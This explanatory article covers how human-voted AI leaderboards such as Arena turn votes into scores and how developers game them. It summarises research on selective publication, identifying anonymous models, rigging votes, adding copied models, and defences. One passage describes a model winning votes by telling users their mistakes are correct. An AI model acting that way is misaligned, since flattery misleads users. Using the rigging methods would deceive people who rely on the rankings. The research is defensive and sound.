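# Human-preference leaderboards and how AI developers game them

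## How a human-voted leaderboard turns votes into a ranking

A human-preference leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their answers. A visitor to the leaderboard's website types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method then turns a large number of these votes into one score per model. The best-known such leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It first ranked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and now also ranks image and video generators. Developers cite their rankings when they launch a model, which gives them a reason to look for ways to raise their scores.

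### Why fixed tests fell short

Before 2023, developers mostly compared language models on fixed tests such as MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A program can grade MMLU by checking answers against a key. Such tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. After the success of ChatGPT, however, new chat models came out almost every week, and people used them for open-ended work such as writing a story or planning a trip. These requests have many acceptable answers, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the platform, that it is hard to write a program to grade them.

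*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's main academic paper, came a year later and described two further problems with fixed tests. The questions never change, so they can end up in the text used to train new models. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability, a problem researchers call contamination. Also, for many complex tasks, nobody can establish a single correct answer. To address both problems, the platform takes fresh questions from users and has the same users judge the answers.

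### One battle, from prompt to reveal

Arena bases its ranking on battles, in which two anonymous models answer the same prompt and a visitor votes on the answers. For example, a visitor might ask for a polite email declining a wedding invitation. Two answers appear side by side, and the visitor votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide yet can send both models a follow-up message and vote later. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

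Most battles are short. The platform had collected roughly 243,000 by January 2024, and their conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges, with prompts of about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers of about 269. The ranking used only votes that people cast before seeing the models' names. The researchers filtered out conversations that contained words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic", since a model that mentions its maker is no longer anonymous. They asked voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because people grade by different standards. Two people might give the same email a seven and a nine, but each can still say which of two emails they would rather send.

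Voters may skim, so Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against more careful judgements. They asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a random sample of battles without knowing which model wrote which answer, and to verify facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. The crowd's vote matched a student's judgement in 73% to 83% of cases, while two students matched each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

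Careless voting also makes strong and weak models look closer together than they are, because random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo beat the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of the sampled battles according to the crowd's votes, but in 89% and 87% according to the two students. The sample was small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### From votes to scores

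Zheng and colleagues wanted a scoring method that would produce a single ranking, place a new model after relatively few trials, and not require votes on every pair of models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Chess ratings offered a solution because they predict results even between players who have never met.

Each model gets a number, R. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

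P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in a 1952 paper. An AI model's Arena score is its R on this chess-like scale.

Take a model that leads another by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so voters should prefer the leading model in 64 of 100 battles. The same sum for other gaps gives these win rates:

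| Lead in Arena score | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 17 points | 52% |
| 38 points | 55% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A model that trails by 17 points therefore still wins 48 battles in 100, and few users would notice the difference in a day's work. The win rate also measures only how often voters prefer an answer, because a narrow preference and an overwhelming one each count as one vote.

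Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with the constant e (about 2.718) in place of 10 and without the 400, and they set one model's score to zero. Multiplying the gaps in their version by about 174 converts them to Arena points.

The platform has made one important change to how it calculates scores. At launch it used the Elo system, which updates ratings after every game. A model rated 1000 has an expected result of 0.36 against one rated 1100. If it wins, its result is 1, so its rating rises by the difference, 0.64, times a constant, K, which the operator chooses. Recent games count for more, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. That suits a chess player who improves over the years, but a language model does not improve with practice if its weights (the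 numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) stay fixed.

In December 2023 LMSYS, the research group that ran the platform, therefore announced a new way of calculating scores in an update to its users, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The new method uses the whole history of battles at once, regardless of order, and finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a technique called maximum likelihood estimation. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS found that average ratings hardly changed, but the new method estimated their uncertainty much better. Developers often still write "Elo" when they mean an Arena score.

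University of Michigan researchers compared four ranking methods from AI leaderboards, sports and gaming. They found that the choice of method, and how it was implemented, could change the results produced from the same crowd votes (University of Michigan, 2025).

### Scores for models that never met

Because the scores are all on one scale, they also predict results for pairs of models that have never battled. Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of their battles, and B beats model C equally often. A is then 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. The real platform has hundreds of such chains through different intermediate models, and the calculation finds the scores that best fit them all. For the first week, with nine models and 4,700 votes, Zheng and colleagues found that the predicted win rates agreed relatively well with the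 observed ones.

A score from a limited number of votes is an estimate, so Arena publishes it with a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. LMSYS first computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, recalculating the scores for each sample and measuring how much they varied. The current software, which LMArena released as an open-source package before it was renamed Arena, computes the intervals directly with a formula.

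If a model fights 1,000 battles without ties against an equally strong opponent whose score is known exactly, chance alone can shift its measured win rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, or about 22 Arena points. With 8,000 battles, the average per model in early 2024, the margin shrinks to about 8 points. A 17-point lead can therefore be luck after 1,000 battles but is probably real after 8,000.

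Ranks inherit this uncertainty. Since November 2025 Arena has shown two figures for each model: a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end exceeds the model's lower end. Consider a model with an interval from 1480 to 1500 and four invented rivals:

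- Rival P, from 1505 to 1515, lies entirely above it.
- Rival Q, from 1490 to 1510, overlaps with it.
- Rival R, from 1470 to 1485, overlaps with it too.
- Rival S, from 1440 to 1460, lies entirely below it.

Only P is certain to be ahead of the model, but Q and R could be too, so the model's rank spread is 2 to 4. A headline that gives a single rank leaves out this range.

### What the calculation takes for granted

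Confidence intervals account for random variation in a finite number of votes, but not for failures of the assumptions that make the scores comparable. Three of these assumptions matter for everything that developers can do to a leaderboard.

The sampling of battles must be unbiased. If beginners judged most of B's battles with A, and programmers judged most of its battles with C, B's results would be a poor basis for comparing A with C. Arena gives extra battles to new and leading models, and in the period that Chiang and colleagues describe, it also favoured pairs of similar strength because votes on those pairs are more informative. To correct for this, the calculation weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing its pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. This weighting corrects for an uneven choice of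 pairs, but not for differences in who votes or what they ask.

The models and the mix of prompts and voters must also stay fairly stable while votes accumulate. The mix matters because win rates can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues drew 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses of GPT-4 and the open model Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. An influx of programmers would therefore widen the gap between the two models even if neither changed.

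In 2023, LMSYS tried to compare two versions of GPT-4 that had collected votes in different months. OpenAI had replaced the March version with a June version, and the platform had retired the older one. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. Users may have preferred the older model, but the gap could also have arisen because the voting public might have changed, or because the March version had never faced the models added after July. LMSYS could not tell from the existing votes, so it put the March version back on the platform. After 1,000 new votes, it was still performing well, which is some evidence that users did prefer it.

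The battles must also connect all the models into one network. If a group of models faced only each other, one could add 200 points to each of their ratings and the ratings would fit the results just as well, so the votes would contain no information about how the group compares with the rest. A single shared opponent is enough to link two groups mathematically, but every comparison between the groups then depends on that opponent's battles. Retiring a model removes a source of new links, so comparisons between older and newer models come to depend on fewer battles, or on battles from a time when voters asked for different things.

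### How a model gets on the list

Arena limits its public leaderboard to models that people can use elsewhere, according to the platform's rules as of 30 April 2026 in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer can meet this condition by publishing the model's weights, selling access through a programming interface, or offering the model in a public service such as the Gemini app. A model may also appear on Arena first if the public gets access within two weeks of the score's release. Arena adds the model to the pool and lists it once its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

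Developers can also have Arena test an unreleased model under a code name that hides who made it. Once the model has enough votes, Arena sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The rules let a developer test several code-named, unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, before choosing what to publish.

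Some code names become famous. In the summer of 2025, users came across an image model called "Nano-Banana", which Arena identified that August as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People kept using the nickname for the released product.

### Size and similar boards

The platform collected 4,700 votes in its first week and had 240,000 by January 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*, a post marking a revenue milestone. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors can chat with a single model without voting. By October Arena was reporting tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

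Other organisations have applied the same idea to narrower fields. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs an image arena in which visitors choose between two pictures for the same prompt. GenAI-Arena, an academic project, collects votes on generated images and videos. Design Arena focuses on visual design. According to the investment-research site Sacra, it opened in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users, and had about 5.3 million users by August 2026.

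Yupp, where the general public compared chat models, was a closer match for Arena, but it shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left. Design Arena's growth makes that claim too strong for image and web design, but it seems about right for general chat. When one board dominates a field, a developer who wants a public ranking by human voters has few alternatives.

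### Rank as a goal

In conference slides also titled *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the platform's ranking in their launch announcements.

Microsoft went further in 2026 and put its models' Arena ranks in its headlines. It published *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026), about a text-to-image model, on 26 May, and *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), about the model's successor, on 10 August. Both announcements gave the rank in the first sentence, before describing what the model can do. Both also invited readers to try the model on Arena that day and said it would be available on Microsoft's own test site within days or weeks.

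The August announcement reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version. By the formula, voters should prefer the new model's picture in about 61% of direct comparisons with the old one. This is a solid improvement for an update after less than three months, though more modest than the number may suggest to a reader who doesn't know the scale. Microsoft also described the release as a step in building its "hill-climbing machine for image generation". In engineering, hill climbing means making many small changes and keeping each one that raises a chosen measure. Microsoft names quality and usefulness for creative work as its aims, but the only measurements it gives in the announcement are Arena scores.

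Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. An Arena score can be a good guide to usefulness as long as developers improve their models for reasons other than winning votes. Once a team tries many changes and keeps those that win votes, it will keep the ones that make answers more useful and any that please voters without helping them, since the score rises by the same amount in both cases.

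## What a vote measures, and what counts as gaming

Arena asks visitors which of two answers is better and leaves them to decide what "better" means. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter telling a tenant that the rent will go up. Her vote could reflect any of four things:

- She likes one letter more, perhaps because it sounds warmer or looks tidier.
- One letter is correct, in that it gives the notice period the law requires.
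- One letter is more useful for her task, because the tenant will accept the increase without a dispute.
- One letter is better for people who did not vote. The tenant, for example, gains from a letter that explains how to challenge the increase.

A voter comparing two letters to a tenant knows which one she likes. She could check the notice period but may not bother. She won't learn whether the letter worked until weeks later, and she has little reason to consider the tenant. Her vote is therefore direct evidence of what she likes, but only indirect evidence of whether the notice period is right, whether the letter will work, and how it will affect the tenant.

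The same answer often wins on all four counts, but not always. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, described a battle in which the voter chose an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. As for people outside the vote, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that they had studied models' helpfulness but not their safety, which they thought needed a separate evaluation.

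### Who votes, and on what

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted, fewer than three times each on average. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

The topics were more varied. The researchers grouped the prompts by subject into 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the total. Coding as a whole made up a much bigger share, with 280,000 of 1.5 million votes (19%), according to 2024 conference slides from LMSYS. Nearly all of the data came from people typing into a chat website, and Chiang and colleagues warned that it might not represent specialised fields or the use of models inside other companies' products.

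Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw a harsher conclusion in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They write that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. Their point about long tasks is fair, since most battles are short. But the evidence they cite on persuasion concerns private testing and unequal access to data, which is less relevant than checks of the votes themselves.

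### How often voters agree with careful judges

Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed with graduate students 73% to 83% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because every battle they checked pitted GPT-4-Turbo against one of two much weaker models. Leaving ties aside, two judges who never read the answers but picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as the crowd and the students did would still agree in 67% to 75% of battles, depending on the opponent and the student. The actual agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than this in three of the four comparisons, and no higher in the fourth. The check shows that the crowd can recognise a much stronger model, but provides little evidence about whether it can distinguish two models of similar strength.

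Surge AI later reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company does not explain in its post how it chose the votes or who rejudged them, and it competes with free crowd voting, so the figure is weak evidence of the true error rate. Agreement would also naturally be lower if the battles were between closely matched models.

Even careful judges disagree when a question has no single good answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students with an interest in language technology and gave them unlimited time. The students compared essay-like answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, and rated five aspects, including reasoning and writing style. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100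 is complete agreement. Across four pairs of models and five aspects, the 20 scores ranged from −12 to 27, and 17 were below 12.

Zhao and colleagues call votes on such questions arbitrary but do not want to discard them. If people cannot agree on which of two models writes the better essay, the models may be about equally good at it, and a leaderboard should reflect that. But if such questions dominate the votes, they can hide real differences in other work, such as programming.

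### A definition of gaming

Gaming a leaderboard means raising a model's score without a matching improvement in what readers think the score measures. Most readers of a launch announcement probably think a high Arena rank means the model will give them better answers. The definition does not depend on the developer's intentions, which outsiders can rarely establish, because an inflated score misleads readers even if nobody meant it to.

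There are five main routes, and each makes a different assumption false:

| Route | What happens | What readers wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Selective publication | A developer tests several private variants and publishes only the best scorer | The score contains no more luck than any other |
| Substitution | One version earns the score and the developer releases another under the same name | The model they can use is the one that earned the score |
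| Tuning to voters' tastes | A developer trains a model to produce whatever voters reward, such as longer answers | Voters preferred the substance of the answers |
| Training on the platform's data | A developer trains a model on prompts and votes from the leaderboard | The model would do as well on requests from elsewhere |
| Manipulating votes | Someone adds votes, prompts or rival models in order to move a particular model | The votes are an honest sample of what users ask and prefer |

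Developers are publicly known to have used some of these routes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that one provider tested 27 private variants before a release. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of substitution.

### Hard cases

The same change to a model can be an improvement for some readers and gaming for others. Suppose a developer makes its model friendlier because users like friendly answers. Friendliness is part of what makes an answer good for someone who wants company or encouragement, so for them the higher score is deserved. But a warm tone adds little for someone checking a tax rule, and if it raises the score, readers who want better tax answers are misled. The change becomes gaming for nearly everyone if the model gets friendlier by telling people that their mistakes are correct.

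A developer that trains its model to write better Hungarian may gain votes from Hungarian speakers, and it deserves them. If the developer instead recruits people to send the leaderboard thousands of Hungarian prompts, its score also rises, even though the model is no better than before.

Testing many variants falls between legitimate improvement and gaming. A team that tries ten versions and releases the best one is doing ordinary product development, and part of the winner's lead is likely to be real. The rest is luck, because the version with the highest measured score is often one that happened to draw favourable battles, and only this part of the lead counts as gaming.

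### When pleasing millions of people is good

LMArena, the platform's operator, defends developers who tune their models to win votes. According to the AI news site The Decoder, it told Singh and colleagues that it is a positive thing if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". In a longer reply, it argued that any sizeable gain in score requires a substantial improvement in the model. Its introduction to the platform describes preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concludes that everyone should have a say in how AI develops.

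This defence works well where the quality of an answer depends mostly on whether people like it, as with jokes, bedtime stories and birthday poems. It also works, though less well, for requests whose results people can check on the spot, such as a web page, where voters can see whether it displays properly.

For other requests, the defence holds only if voters' first impressions match what they would think after using the answer, the people who later use the model want roughly what the voters wanted, and the model's answers do not please voters at other people's expense. The landlord's letter could fail all three conditions. The operator's claim that only improvements raise the score does not support the defence, because it is true by definition if "improvement" means winning more votes, and otherwise it assumes the point in dispute.

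Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, said that a Gemini model had once led the ranking by a wide margin although he had found it disappointing, while Claude 3.5, one of his favourites for daily use, ranked much lower. One engineer's experience doesn't outweigh a large number of votes, but the mismatch is unsurprising if he uses models for different tasks than most visitors do.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed taking the operator at its word and releasing all the voting data, so that every developer could optimise for the same preferences. Its author expected this to make the leaderboard fairer and to make people ask whether they care who ranks first. If every developer tuned equally hard to the votes, a small lead might reflect little more than who had tuned best.

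### Careless votes

Visitors come to the platform for free access to good models, and nothing rewards them for voting carefully. To test how much careless voting affects the rankings, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published votes covering 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 21st.

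The test covered only three models, which together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, and a model with more votes would have moved less. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. A single careless vote looks like an honest difference of taste, so the platform cannot simply delete such votes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing all of a person's votes with the general ranking, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. They also suggest asking voters for their reasons.

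### When two votes decide first place

Even a board full of sincere votes can have a fragile top rank. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every possible set would take far too long. They therefore estimated how strongly each vote pushed the two leading scores apart, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. They ran the same check on basketball results and on MT-bench, a test of 80 prepared questions:

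| Data | Removals that changed first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena (web design), human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

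The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. The Bradley–Terry calculation gives upsets like these extra influence. A model is expected to lose only 9 of 100 battles against an opponent rated 400 points below it, so such a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

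The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The two leaders were also closely related models with nearly equal scores, so a user would have lost little by choosing either. Still, the finding shows that first place alone can mean little. Confidence intervals help, but not always. In some arenas, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for uncertainty lost that status when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

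Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier than Chatbot Arena because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-bench was also far sturdier when an AI model judged both, so the experts are probably not the main reason. The questions may matter more, and so may the small number of models, since comparing only six leaves more room for clear gaps between them. To make arenas sturdier, the researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialised ones to people who can judge them.

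### How many votes it takes to rig a ranking

Close scores also make deliberate manipulation easier. An attacker who wants to favour one model first has to recognise its answers, since the site hides the names. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple statistics on wording were enough to pick out a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

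They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Their imaginary attacker voted only when the chosen model seemed to be present:

| Simulated move | Dishonest votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st place | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send many more prompts than votes because each of the about 130 models on the board appears in only about one battle in 65. A newly added model appears more often, so it is an easier target. Zhao and colleagues saw this on the live site in October 2024, when a fifth of the answers they received came from a family of models that its developer released two days later.

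Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also promote a model by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. All the scores come from one joint calculation, so a vote between two rivals changes their scores and can let a third model pass one of them. In simulations that added 20,000 new battles to about 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who cast dishonest votes only in the promoted model's own battles raised it by about 4 places on average, while one who manipulated the votes in all the new battles raised it by about 10. Some rises needed only hundreds of votes. The model rose 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared in the new battles, and adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

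These results assumed that the attacker could identify every model. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess their identities, the average gain was 3 to 5 places. Most of the targets in these simulations were older or smaller models in the middle and lower parts of the ranking, where climbing is easier.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied manipulation that a search for dishonest voters would miss, because every vote could be sincere. Using a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, they added copies of real battles in whichever language suited a given model best. Extra Hungarian battles lifted Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. Adding as few as 500 battles moved some models.

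Their other method was to enter extra models. This works because a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves much like a Borda count, an election system in which candidates earn points for every rival a voter ranks below them. When every pair of models battles equally often, the scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates. Suppose model A beats model B in 44% of battles and model C in 70%, while B beats C in 60%. A's average is 57% and B's is 58%, so B ranks higher. If someone then enters an exact copy of C, A's average over three opponents rises to about 61% and B's to only about 59%, so A moves ahead although neither model has changed.

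In the simulations, ten well-chosen copies raised a model by up to 15 places, though 1 to 7 was more typical. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised the maximum to 45 places. Even without an attacker, including or excluding one family of models shifted some of the others by 1 to 4 places. Models just below a tight cluster of scores moved most easily, since a small gain in points carried them past several rivals.

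Having more votes gives a leaderboard some protection from manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. In their data, moving a model up 2 or 3 places took less than 2% of the votes. That share would be up to about 2,000 votes on a board with 100,000, and up to about 100,000 on Arena's main text board, which has more than 5 million. The smaller boards for code and search are therefore much easier to manipulate.

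### Defences

From early on, Chatbot Arena had protections that included bot detection and limits on votes per internet address. Chiang and colleagues also tested a statistical check for people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Its stricter setting caught 13 of 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got an automated program past the site's barriers against bots to send 100 prompts and cast a vote. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

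Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the platform on stronger defences and judged them by how much they would raise an attacker's costs. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the chosen model. Requiring people to log in and limiting each account's activity would force an attacker to obtain many accounts, although people might vote differently if they weren't anonymous. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt. At that rate, the simulated climb from second to first place would cost about $99,000, and from fifth to first about $450,000. These sums would stop most pranksters, but a large AI company could afford them.

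Behavioural checks have a similar limit, because an attacker can read the public ranking and imitate an ordinary voter in most battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that the platform could catch such imitators by publishing slightly altered scores, but large alterations would spoil the ranking for everyone else. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite, but their best attacks still raised a model by more than 6 places. That filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

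Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering chosen prompts by grouping prompts by type and giving each group equal weight, so that many questions in one language count no more than a few would. To counter copied models, they tried giving more weight to wins by models that perform well. This cut the largest possible rise in rank from 15 places to 8, but increased the average possible rise from 2.7 places to 2.8.

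### Whether anyone has done it

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer rigged votes on Arena. The operator said in a note in the January 2025 study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Researchers who studied rigging estimated what an attacker could achieve and did not accuse any company. Zhao and colleagues sent their 100 prompts to the live site, and Min and colleagues sent prompts there to check that they could recognise models' answers. But all the changes in rank in these studies come from simulations on copies of the data, so they do not show how well the attacks would work against the live site's current defences.

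The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a careful attacker would be hard to detect. Developers are also better placed than outsiders to rig votes for their own models, because they can keep records of what a model writes or train it to leave a hidden signature. But a company caught casting false votes would have no innocent explanation, whereas it could present private testing and tuning to voters' tastes as ordinary product development, and the platform's rules permit private testing.

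## Private testing and selective publication

A developer that tests several private variants and launches the top scorer gains in two ways. The model may be better than the others, and luck probably raised its score. In April 2025, researchers mostly from the AI company Cohere audited this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. LMArena rejected several of the paper's main claims. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the two gains, which simple statistics can help separate.

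### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model whose true Arena score is 1300. The copies meet different opponents and voters, so one might score 1307 and the other 1297. If the developer publishes only the higher score, the published score will usually be too high, even though each copy's score is right on average.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. For scores of 1297 and 1307, that is 1302 plus 5. Errors in measured scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the standard error, s, is their typical size. The average gap between two such errors is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. Half of that is 0.56s, so publishing the better score from two identical copies of a model inflates the score by 0.56 standard errors on average.

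With N identical variants, the expected excess is c_N × s, where c_N is a number that grows with N:

c_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

This is a special case of a formula for ranked samples in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022). Here φ(x) is the relative likelihood that a particular variant's score is x standard errors from the true score, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the other variants score lower. Multiplying by N accounts for the fact that any of the N variants could be the winner.

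Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more scores is too high on average whenever the scores contain random error, whether or not that error follows a bell curve. If a single variant has a 50% chance of scoring below some level, ten independent variants have only a 0.1% chance of all doing so.

The standard error depends on the number of votes. A battle between equal models is like a coin toss, so the win rate measured over n battles has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points, which gives s ≈ 347/√n. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6.3 points. The expected excess from luck is then:

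| Identical variants | c_N | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

If a developer tested fifty identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best-scoring one would land about 14 points above its true score by luck alone. Users would hardly notice a lead of this size, but it can raise a model several places where scores are close together. The first ten variants account for most of this gain, and the next forty add less than 5 points.

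Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they replace c_N with √(2 ln N), a simpler expression that is always somewhat too large.

### Luck fades, but real differences last

Developers usually test variants that differ in training data, settings or style, and some really are better than others at winning votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. Measured scores also include random error with standard deviation s, so their standard deviation is √(σ² + s²). The winner's expected lead over the average variant is then c_N × √(σ² + s²), and luck accounts for a share of s²/(σ² + s²).

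If 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points and each receives 3,000 votes, their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 21 points. The top variant's expected lead over the average is then about 47 points (2.25 times 21), of which 43 are real and 4, or 9%, are luck. Luck adds 14 points when the variants are identical. It adds less here because a clearly better variant will usually win anyway. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the average effect of luck.

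Votes cast after the developer has made its choice are free of the bias because they cannot have influenced that choice. Suppose 3,000 early votes put the winner 14 points too high. If the platform adds 3,000 fresh votes and scores all 6,000 together, the excess falls to 7 points. After 27,000 fresh votes, it falls to 1.4. If the platform counts only the fresh votes, the excess disappears. More votes would not remove the 43 real points in the other example.

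"Real" here means only that the variant would keep winning votes, whether because its answers are correct or because they are longer or friendlier.

### Public boards have the same bias

The highest of many uncertain scores tends to be too high, even when nobody tests in private. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 tests of language models. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with scores for 173 models. The researchers drew thousands of smaller random sets of these tasks, ranked the models on each set, and checked how far the winner's score on the set exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling the result to the full test, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points.

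The researchers checked the correction by picking winners on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 percentage points without the correction and 0.73 with it. Keeping the questions secret would not reduce this bias, because it comes from the limited number of tasks and not from cheating.

Xu and colleagues could make this correction because every competitor's results were available. When a developer tests in private, outsiders can't see the losing variants or how many there were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead would no longer be convincing evidence.

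How much testing many variants improves the chance of a lucky high score depends on how similar the variants are. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so on a fixed test they are lucky or unlucky together, and testing many of them gives fewer independent chances than the number of variants suggests. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, testing 27 related variants increased the lead needed to be convincing by the same amount as testing 5 to 19 independent ones would. Similarity probably matters less on Arena, where each variant gets different prompts from different people.

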